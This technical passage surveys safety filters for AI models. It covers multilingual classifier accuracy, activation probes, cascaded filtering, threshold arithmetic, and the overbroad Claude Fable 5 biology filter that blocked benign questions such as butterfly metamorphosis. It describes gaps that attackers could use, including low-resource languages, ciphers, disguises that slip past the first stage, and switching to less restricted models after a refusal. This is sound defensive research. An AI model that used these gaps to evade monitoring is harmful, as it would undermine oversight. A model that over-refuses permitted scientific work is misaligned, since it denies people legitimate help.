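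Harmful requests in a regional variety of a language can draw more or fewer unsafe answers than the same requests in the standard form, depending on the model. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested Arabic models on the same harmful requests in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and in five regional varieties. On requests about weapons of mass destruction, Karnak's share of unsafe answers rose from 42.9% in standard Arabic to between 50.2% and 59.3% in the regional varieties, while ALLaM's fell from 19.5% to between 7.4% and 14.3%.

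### How filters perform by language

HaloGuard 2.0-Poly, the multilingual version, has an average F1 score of 83.1 on model answers in 17 languages. The strongest competitor scored with the same labels, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, reached 78.1. PolyGuard, an earlier multilingual filter whose developers also created the benchmark, reached 74.1. The benchmark contains 1,709 conversations, each in all 17 languages. Lenin and colleagues report these F1 scores for HaloGuard 2.0-Poly:

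| Language | F1 | Language | F1 | Language | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88.4 | Portuguese | 85.9 | Arabic | 82.7 |
| English | 87.1 | German | 85.3 | Korean | 82.5 |
| Italian | 86.6 | Dutch | 85.2 | Czech | 82.1 |
| Swedish | 86.2 | Chinese | 83.5 | Thai | 73.9 |
| French | 86.0 | Japanese | 83.4 | Hindi | 64.2 |
| Polish | 85.9 | Russian | 83.3 | | |

The filter missed 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English. It also wrongly flagged 12.8% of harmless answers in Hindi, compared with 4.7% in English. There were about 284 harmful answers in each language, so the filter missed roughly 63 in Hindi and 13 in English.

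The benchmark includes no African languages, and its only South Asian language is Hindi. It omits Bengali, Urdu, Tamil, Indonesian and Vietnamese. Most of its 17 languages have plenty of text online, so the average of 83.1 is a poor guide to how the filter would handle a low-resource language such as Hausa.

HaloGuard 2.0-Poly's lead over other filters may also be smaller on new material. Before corrective training, it scored 64.9, well below Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. Its developers then generated more training data from its failures on this same benchmark, an advantage its competitors presumably lacked. The labels in its multilingual data also apply to whole answers, so training treated every harmful answer as harmful from the first token. Similar data led the English version to classify the prompt instead of the answer.

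Filters score much lower on tests in African languages. Azime and colleagues tested how well filters classify prompts as safe or unsafe in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Nearly half of the filters had an F1 score of 53.1 or lower, when random guessing would score about 50. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the others more often flagged harmless ones. These results apply to input classifiers, because the test used prompts without answers.

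Abdullahi and colleagues tested filters on whole dialogues, which is closer to what an exchange classifier does. They collected questions from 155 African specialists, including health workers and lawyers. For each question, language models wrote a policy and dialogues that obeyed or broke it. The table gives F1 scores with the policy and dialogue both in English, with only the dialogue in one of ten African languages, and with both in that language.

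| Filter | All English | African dialogue, English policy | All African |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

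Comparing one filter's scores across languages is more reliable than comparing filters, because five of the eight apply their own fixed categories rather than the test policies, many of which concern matters such as health misinformation and stereotypes. Every filter except PolyGuard did worse on dialogues in African languages than on English ones, and PolyGuard did poorly in all the languages. Performance also varied between African languages. With English policies, models misclassified an average of 19% of Swahili dialogues and 41% of those in Ewe, a language spoken in Ghana.

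Translating the policies did not reliably help. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did better with English policies, while DynaGuard did better with translated ones. Poor translation may be part of the reason. On an automatic quality score out of 100, the Igbo dialogues averaged 92.4 and the Igbo policies 42.6. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded every pair in which the dialogue or the policy scored below 70, which left 98 of the 388 Igbo pairs and removed an eleventh language, Tumbuka, entirely. The published scores therefore exclude the worst translations and some of the languages that filters probably handle worst.

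### Chemical and biological content

These benchmarks mostly measure harm in general, from fraud to hate speech. A filter could do well on them in Swahili and still fail to distinguish a chemistry lecture from working instructions. SalamahBench is more useful here because it reports a separate category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though some prompts in that category concern high-yield explosives.

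To test filters, Abdelnasser and colleagues had two people label each of 1,440 answers from Arabic models, with a third settling disagreements. The weapons category had 120 answers, 63 of them unsafe. Qwen3Guard caught 55 of the 63, Llama Guard 4 caught 21 and PolyGuard caught six. PolyGuard's training data includes Arabic, so training a filter on a language does not guarantee good detection in it. Qwen3Guard had the advantage of a strict setting that counted borderline answers as unsafe. It wrongly flagged about five of the 57 safe answers.

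The true detection rates may be lower than the measured ones. The researchers aimed for a sample in which at least one filter had flagged about half of the answers, so it probably contains too few of the harmful answers that every filter missed. The test also had no English answers for comparison, so it can't show how much of the weakness is due to Arabic, and it doesn't separate chemistry from biology.

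It also provides little evidence about whether dialects are a problem for output filters, because the models wrote 1,418 of the 1,440 answers in standard Arabic, even though five-sixths of the prompts were in regional varieties. An output filter therefore mostly processes standard Arabic, although an input classifier still has to handle dialect. This may change as models become better at answering in dialect.

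### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to train on more languages, which Sharma and colleagues did by translating their English examples. PolyGuard's developers assembled 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, which *FanarGuard* (2025), a paper on an Arabic filter, describes as a mixture of real multilingual conversations and human-checked machine translations. Translating into every language would be expensive, so *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity, trains on translations into 13 well-resourced ones and relies on the similarities to cover the rest. *IndicGuard* (2026) uses a dataset for ten South Asian languages and reports consistent gains over CultureGuard.

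Region-specific training data can make even a small filter useful. Azime and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter classifier on African examples, and its results were competitive with those of Google's nine-billion-parameter ShieldGemma. The smaller classifier still did better in English than in the African languages.

Hazardous text is harder to translate than ordinary text because the translation model may refuse. Abdelnasser and colleagues detected 157 refusals while producing the regional versions of their prompts, and recovered all but two through retries and a second model. A developer who doesn't check for refusals loses examples from the categories that matter most. Someone also has to confirm that the translated examples are still labeled correctly, and few people who know a language such as Ewe also have the technical knowledge to check weapons content.

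Instead of retraining the filter, an operator could translate each answer into English and run the English filter on the result. This adds computation, and it delays the answer because a translator usually needs at least a full sentence. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored about 12 points higher on English dialogues than on ones in African languages with the same kind of English policy, and a perfect translator might recover most of that difference. A real translator would recover less, and probably least in the languages where the filter most needs help. It might also refuse to translate a hazardous recipe, or blur the details that make it usable. The operator then has to decide what to do when translation fails. Blocking the answer would withhold the recipe but would also deny service to many harmless speakers of that language.

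Setting a threshold for each language takes less computation, but the operator needs labelled examples in each language to choose it. In the earlier case, where the Hausa recipe scored 0.6 and harmless talk 0.1, lowering the threshold to 0.5 would solve the problem. It could not do so for HaloGuard 2.0-Poly in Hindi, where the filter missed 22.2% of harmful answers and flagged 12.8% of harmless ones, both well above the English rates. A lower threshold would reduce the misses but flag more harmless answers. A separate threshold corrects scores that are too high or too low across a whole language, but it can't help a classifier that fails to distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones. The system also has to identify the language first, which is difficult when a message mixes two.

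Activation probes, which read the guarded model's internal states, might avoid some of this mismatch. If the model represents the Millstone recipe similarly in English and Hausa, a probe trained on English examples could detect it in both languages. This would take little extra computation because the model has already produced those states. But a developer would have to test whether the representations are similar enough in each language. If the guarded model handles a language poorly, its internal states may be no easier to classify than the text.

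### Does a weak language also weaken the answer?

A model that performs poorly in a language may also give worse technical help in it, which would reduce the danger from a weak filter. Azime and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna's score for linguistic quality fell from 99.0 in English to 86.2 in the African languages, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 74.1 to 8.4. Many of the weaker models' answers were too garbled or incomplete to help, and an automatic grader could misclassify these as refusals. Some of the apparent safety in these languages is therefore due to poor language ability and may disappear as models improve.

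This is indirect evidence about hazardous knowledge, because the graders assessed language, not scientific accuracy. An awkward Hausa sentence can still correctly specify 600 g of flour and 14 hours of fermentation. The loss may also not apply if the model replies in a language it handles better, as the Arabic models did when they answered dialect prompts in standard Arabic. But that reply would also be easier for the output filter to classify.

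The main concern is languages that the guarded model handles well but the filter handles poorly. Luna's results suggest that strong models already write usable text in several African languages, while many openly available filters do little better than chance on prompts in those languages. Companies' own filters may be better, but they are usually smaller than the models they guard, and larger general-purpose models tended to do best in the African-language tests.

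## Activation probes and two-stage filtering

An activation probe uses the guarded model's internal states, so it may catch text that the guarded model processes correctly but a smaller classifier misclassifies. It also takes almost no extra compute to run. Developers therefore use probes as the first stage of a cascade, in which the probe screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a check that takes more compute.

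### From internal states to a score

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built joins the activations from every layer into one long vector, ψ_t, for the token at position t. It then computes

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t)

where W holds one weight for each activation and b is a constant. The raw score z_t, or logit, can be any positive or negative number. The function σ converts it into p_t, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, and a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

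The formula is the same as for a simple topic classifier, but the vector comes from the guarded model. Training sets only W and b and leaves the guarded model unchanged. Activations that tend to be high when the model writes out exact baking quantities will probably get positive weights. The activations at each token also depend on the earlier conversation, so the probe takes the question into account, as an exchange classifier does.

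How well a probe works depends on which activations it reads. A probe that read all the layers missed about 1.4% of the attacks in a test set, and every version that read fewer layers did worse. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* compares different kinds of activation within each layer of three small open models. Most earlier work used the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. Probes that read the output of each layer's components before the model added it to that total did better on both biology and chemistry.

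### Averaging over 16 tokens

One token can get a high score by chance, or because it is an alarming word in a harmless sentence. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over the latest 16 tokens during training:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose logits are averaged over a 16-token window, and the tokens in an answer about bread normally have a logit of −4. If one token jumps to 6, the average rises only to about −3.4, which still indicates harmless text with high confidence. If the answer starts giving a hazardous recipe and every token then scores 6, the average passes zero at the seventh such token. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

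When the probe is in use, it replaces this average with one that needs less memory:

ẑ_t = γ · z_t + (1 − γ) · ẑ_(t−1)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the newest token. The system only has to store the previous average instead of the last 16 scores.

Smoothing makes it harder to detect very short disclosures, which HaloGuard 2.0 catches with its higher threshold. In the example, four harmful tokens can raise the 16-token average only to −1.5. A smoothed probe is better at detecting the long, detailed answers that a novice would need than the single fact that an expert might lack.

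### Why a harmless opening should keep a low score

The second change deals with openings that appear in both harmless and harmful answers, such as the first sentence of the two Millstone answers. With one label for each whole exchange, an ordinary loss pushes the score for such an opening towards the fraction of training answers with that opening that turn harmful.

That score is a reasonable forecast but a poor reason to stop an answer. Nothing harmful has appeared yet, so waiting does no harm. A high score for the opening would force the operator to block harmless answers or raise the threshold.

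Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the positions where the probe finds the most evidence of harm. For an exchange with label y, the loss is

L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

where BCE is the penalty defined earlier for a wrong estimate, and the sum in the second line runs over all positions s in the exchange. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. At a very high temperature all positions count equally, while at one near zero only the highest counts. The researchers used τ = 1.

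For example, suppose an exchange has ten positions, nine with an average logit of −4 and one with 3. The position at 3 gets about 99% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.08, compared with 3.6 if all positions counted equally, so the probe is barely penalized for rating the other nine as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is about 3.0, because nearly all the weight falls on the one mistaken score.

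The probe cannot reduce its loss by rating everything harmless, because the weights always add to one. For example, a harmful exchange in which every position scores −4 has a loss of about 4.0. In tests, smoothing and weighting each helped, and combining them worked better than either alone, the cumulative maximum described earlier, or the version that phases the maximum in during training.

### How probes compare with separate classifiers

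To test the probe, Cunningham and colleagues trained it on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and collected about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get CBRN information. None of those red-teamers had contributed to the training data. They compared the probe with two separate classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from a model about a third the size of Haiku 4.5. The researchers set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats.

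The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the larger one. The test may overstate how well all three work, because a flag anywhere in an answer counted as a success, even if harmful text had already appeared. The test also used exchanges cut to 20,000 tokens, a significant limit because the average input on Claude.ai is nearly that long.

Long conversations are a known difficulty for probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes training probes on long inputs as a difficult engineering challenge even with strong infrastructure. It introduces MultiMax, a family of probes that generalises to long inputs better than probes that average over the whole text. The paper's best probes performed about as well as classifiers that used the full Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro models, at a small fraction of the cost.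 The work informed filters against cyberattacks, so it is stronger evidence for probes in general than for any particular biology filter.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* reports results for a probe trained only on English examples and tested in English and other languages. A harmful exchange scored above a harmless one 99.88% of the time in English and 99.66% in the other languages. Training on all the languages raised the non-English figure only to 99.74%. However, the test pooled results from the other languages, so a poor result in a low-resource language such as Hausa could go unnoticed. The harmless exchanges were also ordinary chats, which are easier to separate from attacks than legitimate exchanges about biology are.

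Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's probe also flagged harmless scientific requests, and did so more often than the separate classifiers, but they give no figure. Setting the thresholds on ordinary chats would not have prevented this, because few of those chats concern advanced biology. A filter set to refuse one in a thousand everyday conversations could refuse a much larger share of a virologist's.

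### Isolated technical words

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* attributes part of this problem to the loss. If training concentrates on the highest-scoring positions, the probe can learn to react to a few technical words common in harmful exchanges. Adding harmless biology to the training data had not solved the problem. In one example, a probe trained with the smoothing and weighting described above flagged a novelist's request for believable names for fictional diseases because of the names.

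The paper proposes two changes. The first replaces the weighted loss with the average of the K highest smoothed scores:

z_seq = (1/K) · Σ z̄_t, summed over the K highest values

With K = 8, the probe rates an exchange as harmful only if several windows together score high. But the 16-token windows overlap, so one extreme token can raise the scores of all 16 windows that contain it.

The second change discourages uneven scores in harmless exchanges. It adds a penalty

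V = Σ q_t · (z̄_t − μ)² / Σ q_t

where q_t = σ(z̄_t / 2) gives more weight to suspicious windows and μ is the average score under those weights. A harmless answer with one sharp peak has a large V, so training flattens the peak. The researchers left harmful exchanges out of this penalty because they can contain evidence in separate places, such as a request near the beginning and the missing details much later. Applying the penalty to them too made detection worse.

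At a false positive rate of 1%, the new method caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier streaming probes. This gain is relative, so if an earlier probe caught 60 in 100, the new one would catch about 81. On two biology tests, the researchers scored detection at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with 100 as a perfect score. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new probe scored 96.0 when it had to separate attacks from everyday chats, but only 68.3 when both the harmful and the harmless conversations were about biology.

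The researchers also tested probes on 448 harmless prompts built around alarming biological terms, such as crossword clues, spelling corrections and questions about word origins. All the probes and a fine-tuned classifier did worse on these prompts than on the main tests, so reliance on isolated words is not unique to probes. The new probe still made mistakes with long expert discussions and with players asking for strategy in a game about spreading a disease. Technical words occur throughout those conversations, so requiring evidence from several windows does not help much.

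### The arithmetic of a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how much computation a probe needs with a guarded model that has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or eight billion per token. The classifier therefore needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe, not counting those the guarded model performs anyway.

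A cascade takes advantage of this difference. Its average cost per exchange is

C = c₁ + r · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second stages, and r is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. As with a list of terms used for screening, a false alarm at the first stage adds to the cost but does not block an answer.

Anthropic's first cascade used two separate classifiers. Taking the cost of the second as one unit, the first cost about 0.33 and escalated about 10% of traffic:

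C = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of this 0.43, or about 77%. Even if the first stage escalated nothing, the cascade would still use a third as much compute as running the larger classifier on everything. Reducing the second stage's compute would therefore save little.

A probe almost eliminates the cost of the first stage. In a trial on live traffic, one escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, which gives

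C ≈ 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is roughly an eighth of the first cascade's compute, and the measured ratio is the same. The first cascade used 27.8% as much compute as the original pair of input and output classifiers, and the version with a probe used 3.5%.

Only part of that reduction came from the staging. The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the staging, somewhat less than the 2.3 the simple formula predicts.

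The saving also depends on the traffic. In an offline test, a cascade with a probe stopped more attacks than the Haiku-based classifier alone, at about a hundredth of the cost. On live traffic, with a 5.5% escalation rate, the saving is about eighteenfold. For a service used mainly by biologists, the probe would presumably escalate much more, and the saving would be smaller. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that a probe followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash had lower error on test data than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

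### Combining the two scores

In Anthropic's final system, the second stage does not simply overrule the probe. When the probe escalates an exchange, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads it, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose a student asks how cold fermentation affects rye. The probe reacts to the vocabulary and gives a logit of 1.5, but the classifier gives −4. The combined logit is −0.98, or about a 27% probability of harm. If a disguised recipe gets 3 from the probe and −0.5 from the classifier, which alone would have rated it more likely harmless than harmful, the combined logit is 1.43, or about 81%.

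Combining scores is an old technique called ensembling, and it helps most when the members make different mistakes. For two equally good classifiers whose errors have variance s² and correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

s² · (1 + ρ) / 2

If the two classifiers' errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the second classifier adds nothing. Suppose, for example, that each classifier's scores for harmful exchanges follow a bell curve whose average is two standard deviations above the threshold, so each misses about 2.3% of them. Averaging the two scores and keeping the same threshold lowers the miss rate to about 2.0% if ρ is 0.9, and to about 1.0% if ρ is 0.5.

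Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly their classifiers ranked the attempted attacks. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less than the two separate classifiers did, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers, which takes more compute to run. The researchers chose the weights for these comparisons on the test set, which normally inflates results. The effect is probably small here, because equal weights for the probe and the classifier worked almost as well.

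A probe may make different mistakes from a separate classifier because it uses the guarded model's interpretation of a text, while the classifier has to interpret the text itself. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* provides some evidence for this. On text written in five ciphers that the guarded model had not learned, probes ranked a harmful exchange above a harmless one only 57–67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After the researchers trained the model to read the ciphers, the same probes did so 96–99% of the time without being retrained.

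The probes could therefore detect disguised content only when the model could interpret it. This limitation is less serious than it would be for a separate classifier, because a model that can't interpret a request is unlikely to answer it usefully. This dependence on the model also suggests that a probe could work well against coded wording that a smaller classifier misses.

### OpenAI's two tiers

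Unlike Anthropic's first stage, which looks for harmful exchanges, OpenAI's checks the topic. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a fast classifier that checks whether a message relates to either of two sensitive areas, cybersecurity or biology and chemistry. If it does, the message goes to a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model determines which part of a written list of threats, if any, the answer falls under, and blocks the answer if the risk is high.

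Recognising biology is easier than recognising dangerous biology, so the first tier can be a fast, simple topic check. The second tier then has to separate a vaccine researcher's questions from a weapon maker's, and the operator pays to run it on every conversation about biology. The topic check can also miss an answer that presents a biological procedure as something else, because the answer may not look like biology.

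With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added what it calls activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal states as a probe does. One of their two roles in the larger models, Sol and Terra, is to help identify the topic, alongside an updated version of the older text-based classifiers. If any of these classifiers flags a message, it goes to the safety reasoner, so a disguised answer has to get past all of them.

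The other role is to interrupt answers in what OpenAI calls higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the text the user is receiving while a separate check examines it. The answer then resumes or stops for good. The pause keeps the user from reading harmful content during the second check, but it also delays harmless answers that the first check wrongly flags. The smallest model, Luna, has only the text-based topic check and the safety reasoner.

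OpenAI tested the whole system on a deliberately difficult set of expert-reviewed conversations. For biology, it caught 87.7% of the high-risk prompts, 89.7% of the high-risk answers, and 94.8% overall. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when the system flags either the prompt or the answer, it would have been about 98.7% had misses on the two been independent. The lower result would mean that the system misses both parts of the same conversation more often than chance would predict. In an early test based on scenarios for novel biological threats, the safeguards caught 93.5% of red-teamers' key prompts.

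These figures include cases that the topic check missed, so they are more useful than a score for the safety reasoner alone. However, OpenAI does not report a matching false positive rate, so the figures can't show how well the system separates dangerous biology from legitimate research.

OpenAI changed the design little for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, keeping the two tiers and the activation classifiers. It added a monitor for unauthorised actions by the model, which is a different problem from a user seeking hazardous knowledge. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that newer work on misuse went mainly into the model's refusals and into connecting evidence across conversations. The post describes the activation classifiers as a way to detect cyber abuse, so biology may not have been the main reason for adding them.

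SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model and its safeguards together. OpenAI reports that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. These results include both the model's own refusals and the filter's blocks, and Astra's own refusals had improved considerably, so the gain may have little to do with the filter.

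### What the first stage misses

Because the second stage never sees what the first one passes, the recall of a cascade is

R = R₁ · R₂

where R₁ is the first stage's recall and R₂ is the share of the harmful exchanges it receives that the second stage catches. If R₁ is 98% and R₂ is 95%, the system catches about 93%. If someone finds a disguise that lowers R₁ to 60%, the system can't catch more than 60%, however good the second classifier is.

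This also limits the benefit of ensembling. The separate classifier may detect a recipe that the probe misses, but it runs only if the probe's score is high enough to escalate the exchange.

The usual protection is to set a low threshold for escalation. For their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues chose one that flagged the vast majority of the examples from internal red-teaming. But those examples were attacks people had already tried, and the first stage may do worse on new ones. An operator could also escalate a small random sample of the exchanges that the probe passes. This would stop few attacks directly but would give some indication of what the probe was missing.

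An attacker could also try to keep a probe's score low while still getting a useful answer. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* did not test attackers who adapted to the probe, and lists this as a limitation. Users of a hosted model can't see its activations, which makes such an attack harder, but they can still learn from which answers the system blocks.

A probe is also tied to one model. Its weights apply to particular activations, and a new model may have a different number of activations or use them to represent different things. OpenAI therefore trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Anthropic likewise used the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 in its experiments and those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the final system. The results with ciphers suggest that a lightly modified model may not need a new probe, but a developer would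 have to check.

Training a new probe takes little computation. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of their training data and found that more did not help. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes trained from different random starting points can vary widely in quality, especially more complex ones, so the developer should train several and choose the one that performs best on separate data. The developer also has to reset the threshold for escalation. A separate text classifier avoids most of this work when the guarded model changes, and it is the only option for a company that rents access to another developer's model and can't read its activations.

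## Thresholds, false alarms and what happens after a flag

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more hazardous answers but also blocks more harmless ones. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, even a very accurate filter flags far more harmless exchanges than harmful ones, and this limits what an operator can reasonably do with a flag.

### Setting the threshold

Operators usually start by deciding how many false positives they can accept. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that each system flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. With a sample of 10,000 conversations, a developer would score them all and put the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. Harmless text is useful for this because it is plentiful, while real examples of people seeking weapons are rare. The threshold is still imprecise, since another sample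 of the same size could easily have six or fourteen conversations above it.

Sharma and colleagues had to set two thresholds together, one for the input classifier and one for the output classifier. They tried many combinations and discarded any that exceeded these limits on false positives:

- an added 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several messages;
- 5% on WildChat conversations with a single message;
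- an added 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a test of how often models wrongly refuse harmless prompts.

From the remaining combinations, they chose the one that stopped the most jailbreak attempts.

To see how false positives trade off against misses, suppose the scores of harmless exchanges follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful exchanges follow the same curve centered on 5. A threshold of 3 flags 0.13% of harmless exchanges and misses 2.3% of harmful ones. Raising it to 4 cuts false positives to 0.003% but increases misses to 16%.

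Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer has to improve the classifier so that the two curves lie further apart. If the harmful average were 6 instead of 5, a threshold of 3.5 would flag 0.02% of harmless exchanges and miss 0.6% of harmful ones.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges and 10 of them are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of the rest. On average it flags 9.5 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 530 is correct. In general,

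precision = b · R / (b · R + (1 − b) · F)

where b is the base rate, R is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter catches and F is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. In this example b is one in a million, and the precision is about 0.19%.

The bell curves above give nearly the same result at a threshold of 3.3. The table shows results for the same 10 million exchanges at other thresholds.

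| Threshold | Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges caught, of 10 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 62,100 | 9.9 | 0.016% |
| 3.0 | 13,500 | 9.8 | 0.07% |
| 3.3 | 4,830 | 9.6 | 0.2% |
| 4.0 | 317 | 8.4 | 2.6% |
| 5.0 | 3 | 5.0 | 64% |

This operator would have to let half of the harmful exchanges through to make most flags correct. The figure of 10 harmful exchanges is invented, and the share of correct flags depends heavily on it. With 1,000 harmful exchanges and the original error rates, about 16% of flags would be correct.

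Low precision is tolerable if a flag only blocks an answer. The filter blocks one harmless exchange in 2,000, and the affected user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

False alarms are a bigger problem for human review. Reviewing 5,000 flags at five minutes each would take about 417 hours, more than a week's work for ten people, to find nine or ten real cases. An automated second check can reduce this work. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real cases, reviewers would see about 50 harmless exchanges and eight or nine harmful ones.

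Banning accounts on a single flag would be indefensible, because the operator would ban hundreds of innocent users for every malicious one. Waiting for a second flag is of limited help, because false alarms tend to recur for the same user. If they were independent, the chance that two particular harmless exchanges would both trigger the filter would be one in four million. But a virologist whose first question triggers it will probably ask a second with the same vocabulary, so repeated flags will pick out virologists as well as attackers.

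An operator needs evidence beyond a classifier flag before it bans anyone. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). One case began when a classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible. Leong reports that the user was affiliated with a military research institute and tried to get around the refusal by using less restricted models (*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, 2026).

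Even with this evidence, Anthropic could not determine whether the researchers meant harm. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the company acted on the combination of sensitive work and attempts to conceal it. Leong reports that Anthropic also restricted some suspicious accounts to older, less capable models, a milder measure than a ban.

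### Refusal rates on live traffic

The first Constitutional Classifiers prototype, which Sharma and colleagues tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial service. Their later system, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested its successor in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without affecting what users see. It flagged 0.05% of queries. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.38%, which is a share of conversations, each of which can contain several queries. The two systems also had different rules and guarded different models.

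For a fairer comparison in the second paper, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design, with its separate input and output classifiers. It refused 0.073% of live traffic, and the final system refused about a third less. The exchange classifier alone refused even less, 0.038%, but it took far more compute and red-teamers found more serious vulnerabilities in it.

A filter with a low overall false positive rate can still block biologists often. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million exchanges concern virology or toxicology. If half of the 5,000 false alarms occur in those exchanges, the filter wrongly blocks a quarter of them, even though its overall false positive rate is 0.05%.

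Sharma and colleagues found this kind of concentration in chemistry. They ran their chemical weapons classifiers on 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, which contains everyday users' questions. The classifiers blocked 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% that the guarded model refused by itself. That 3.4% is about nine times the 0.38% that the classifiers had added on general traffic. The rate was higher still on graduate-level exam questions.

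False alarms also accumulate when a model works as an agent, taking many steps to finish one task. Wintermute and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail. If each step had an independent 1% chance of triggering the filter, about 40% of 50-step tasks would fail.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company said at the time that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to a weaker model. That figure was accurate for users as a whole but did not reflect what biologists experienced.

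Anthropic later explained that it had made the filter so broad because Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company's tests suggested that it could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. Harmful and beneficial requests can also be hard to tell apart. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the developers of captopril, a blood pressure drug, first isolated toxic components of snake venom. A skilled attacker can therefore present dangerous work as ordinary research.

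Anthropic could have withheld Fable 5 until it had a more precise classifier. It estimated that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. It expected the broad filter to frustrate biologists, but considered that better than risking potentially catastrophic misuse.

Complaints began immediately. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then disabled the model after a US government export control order on 12 June. When it returned around the start of July, users posted screenshots of flagged questions about mitochondria and how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) also describes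 a doctor's complaint that the model would not list the top unanswered questions in cancer research. Screenshots can't show how often this happened, but they are what one would expect from a filter that blocked almost all biology. The notice shown to users described the safeguards as "intentionally broad".

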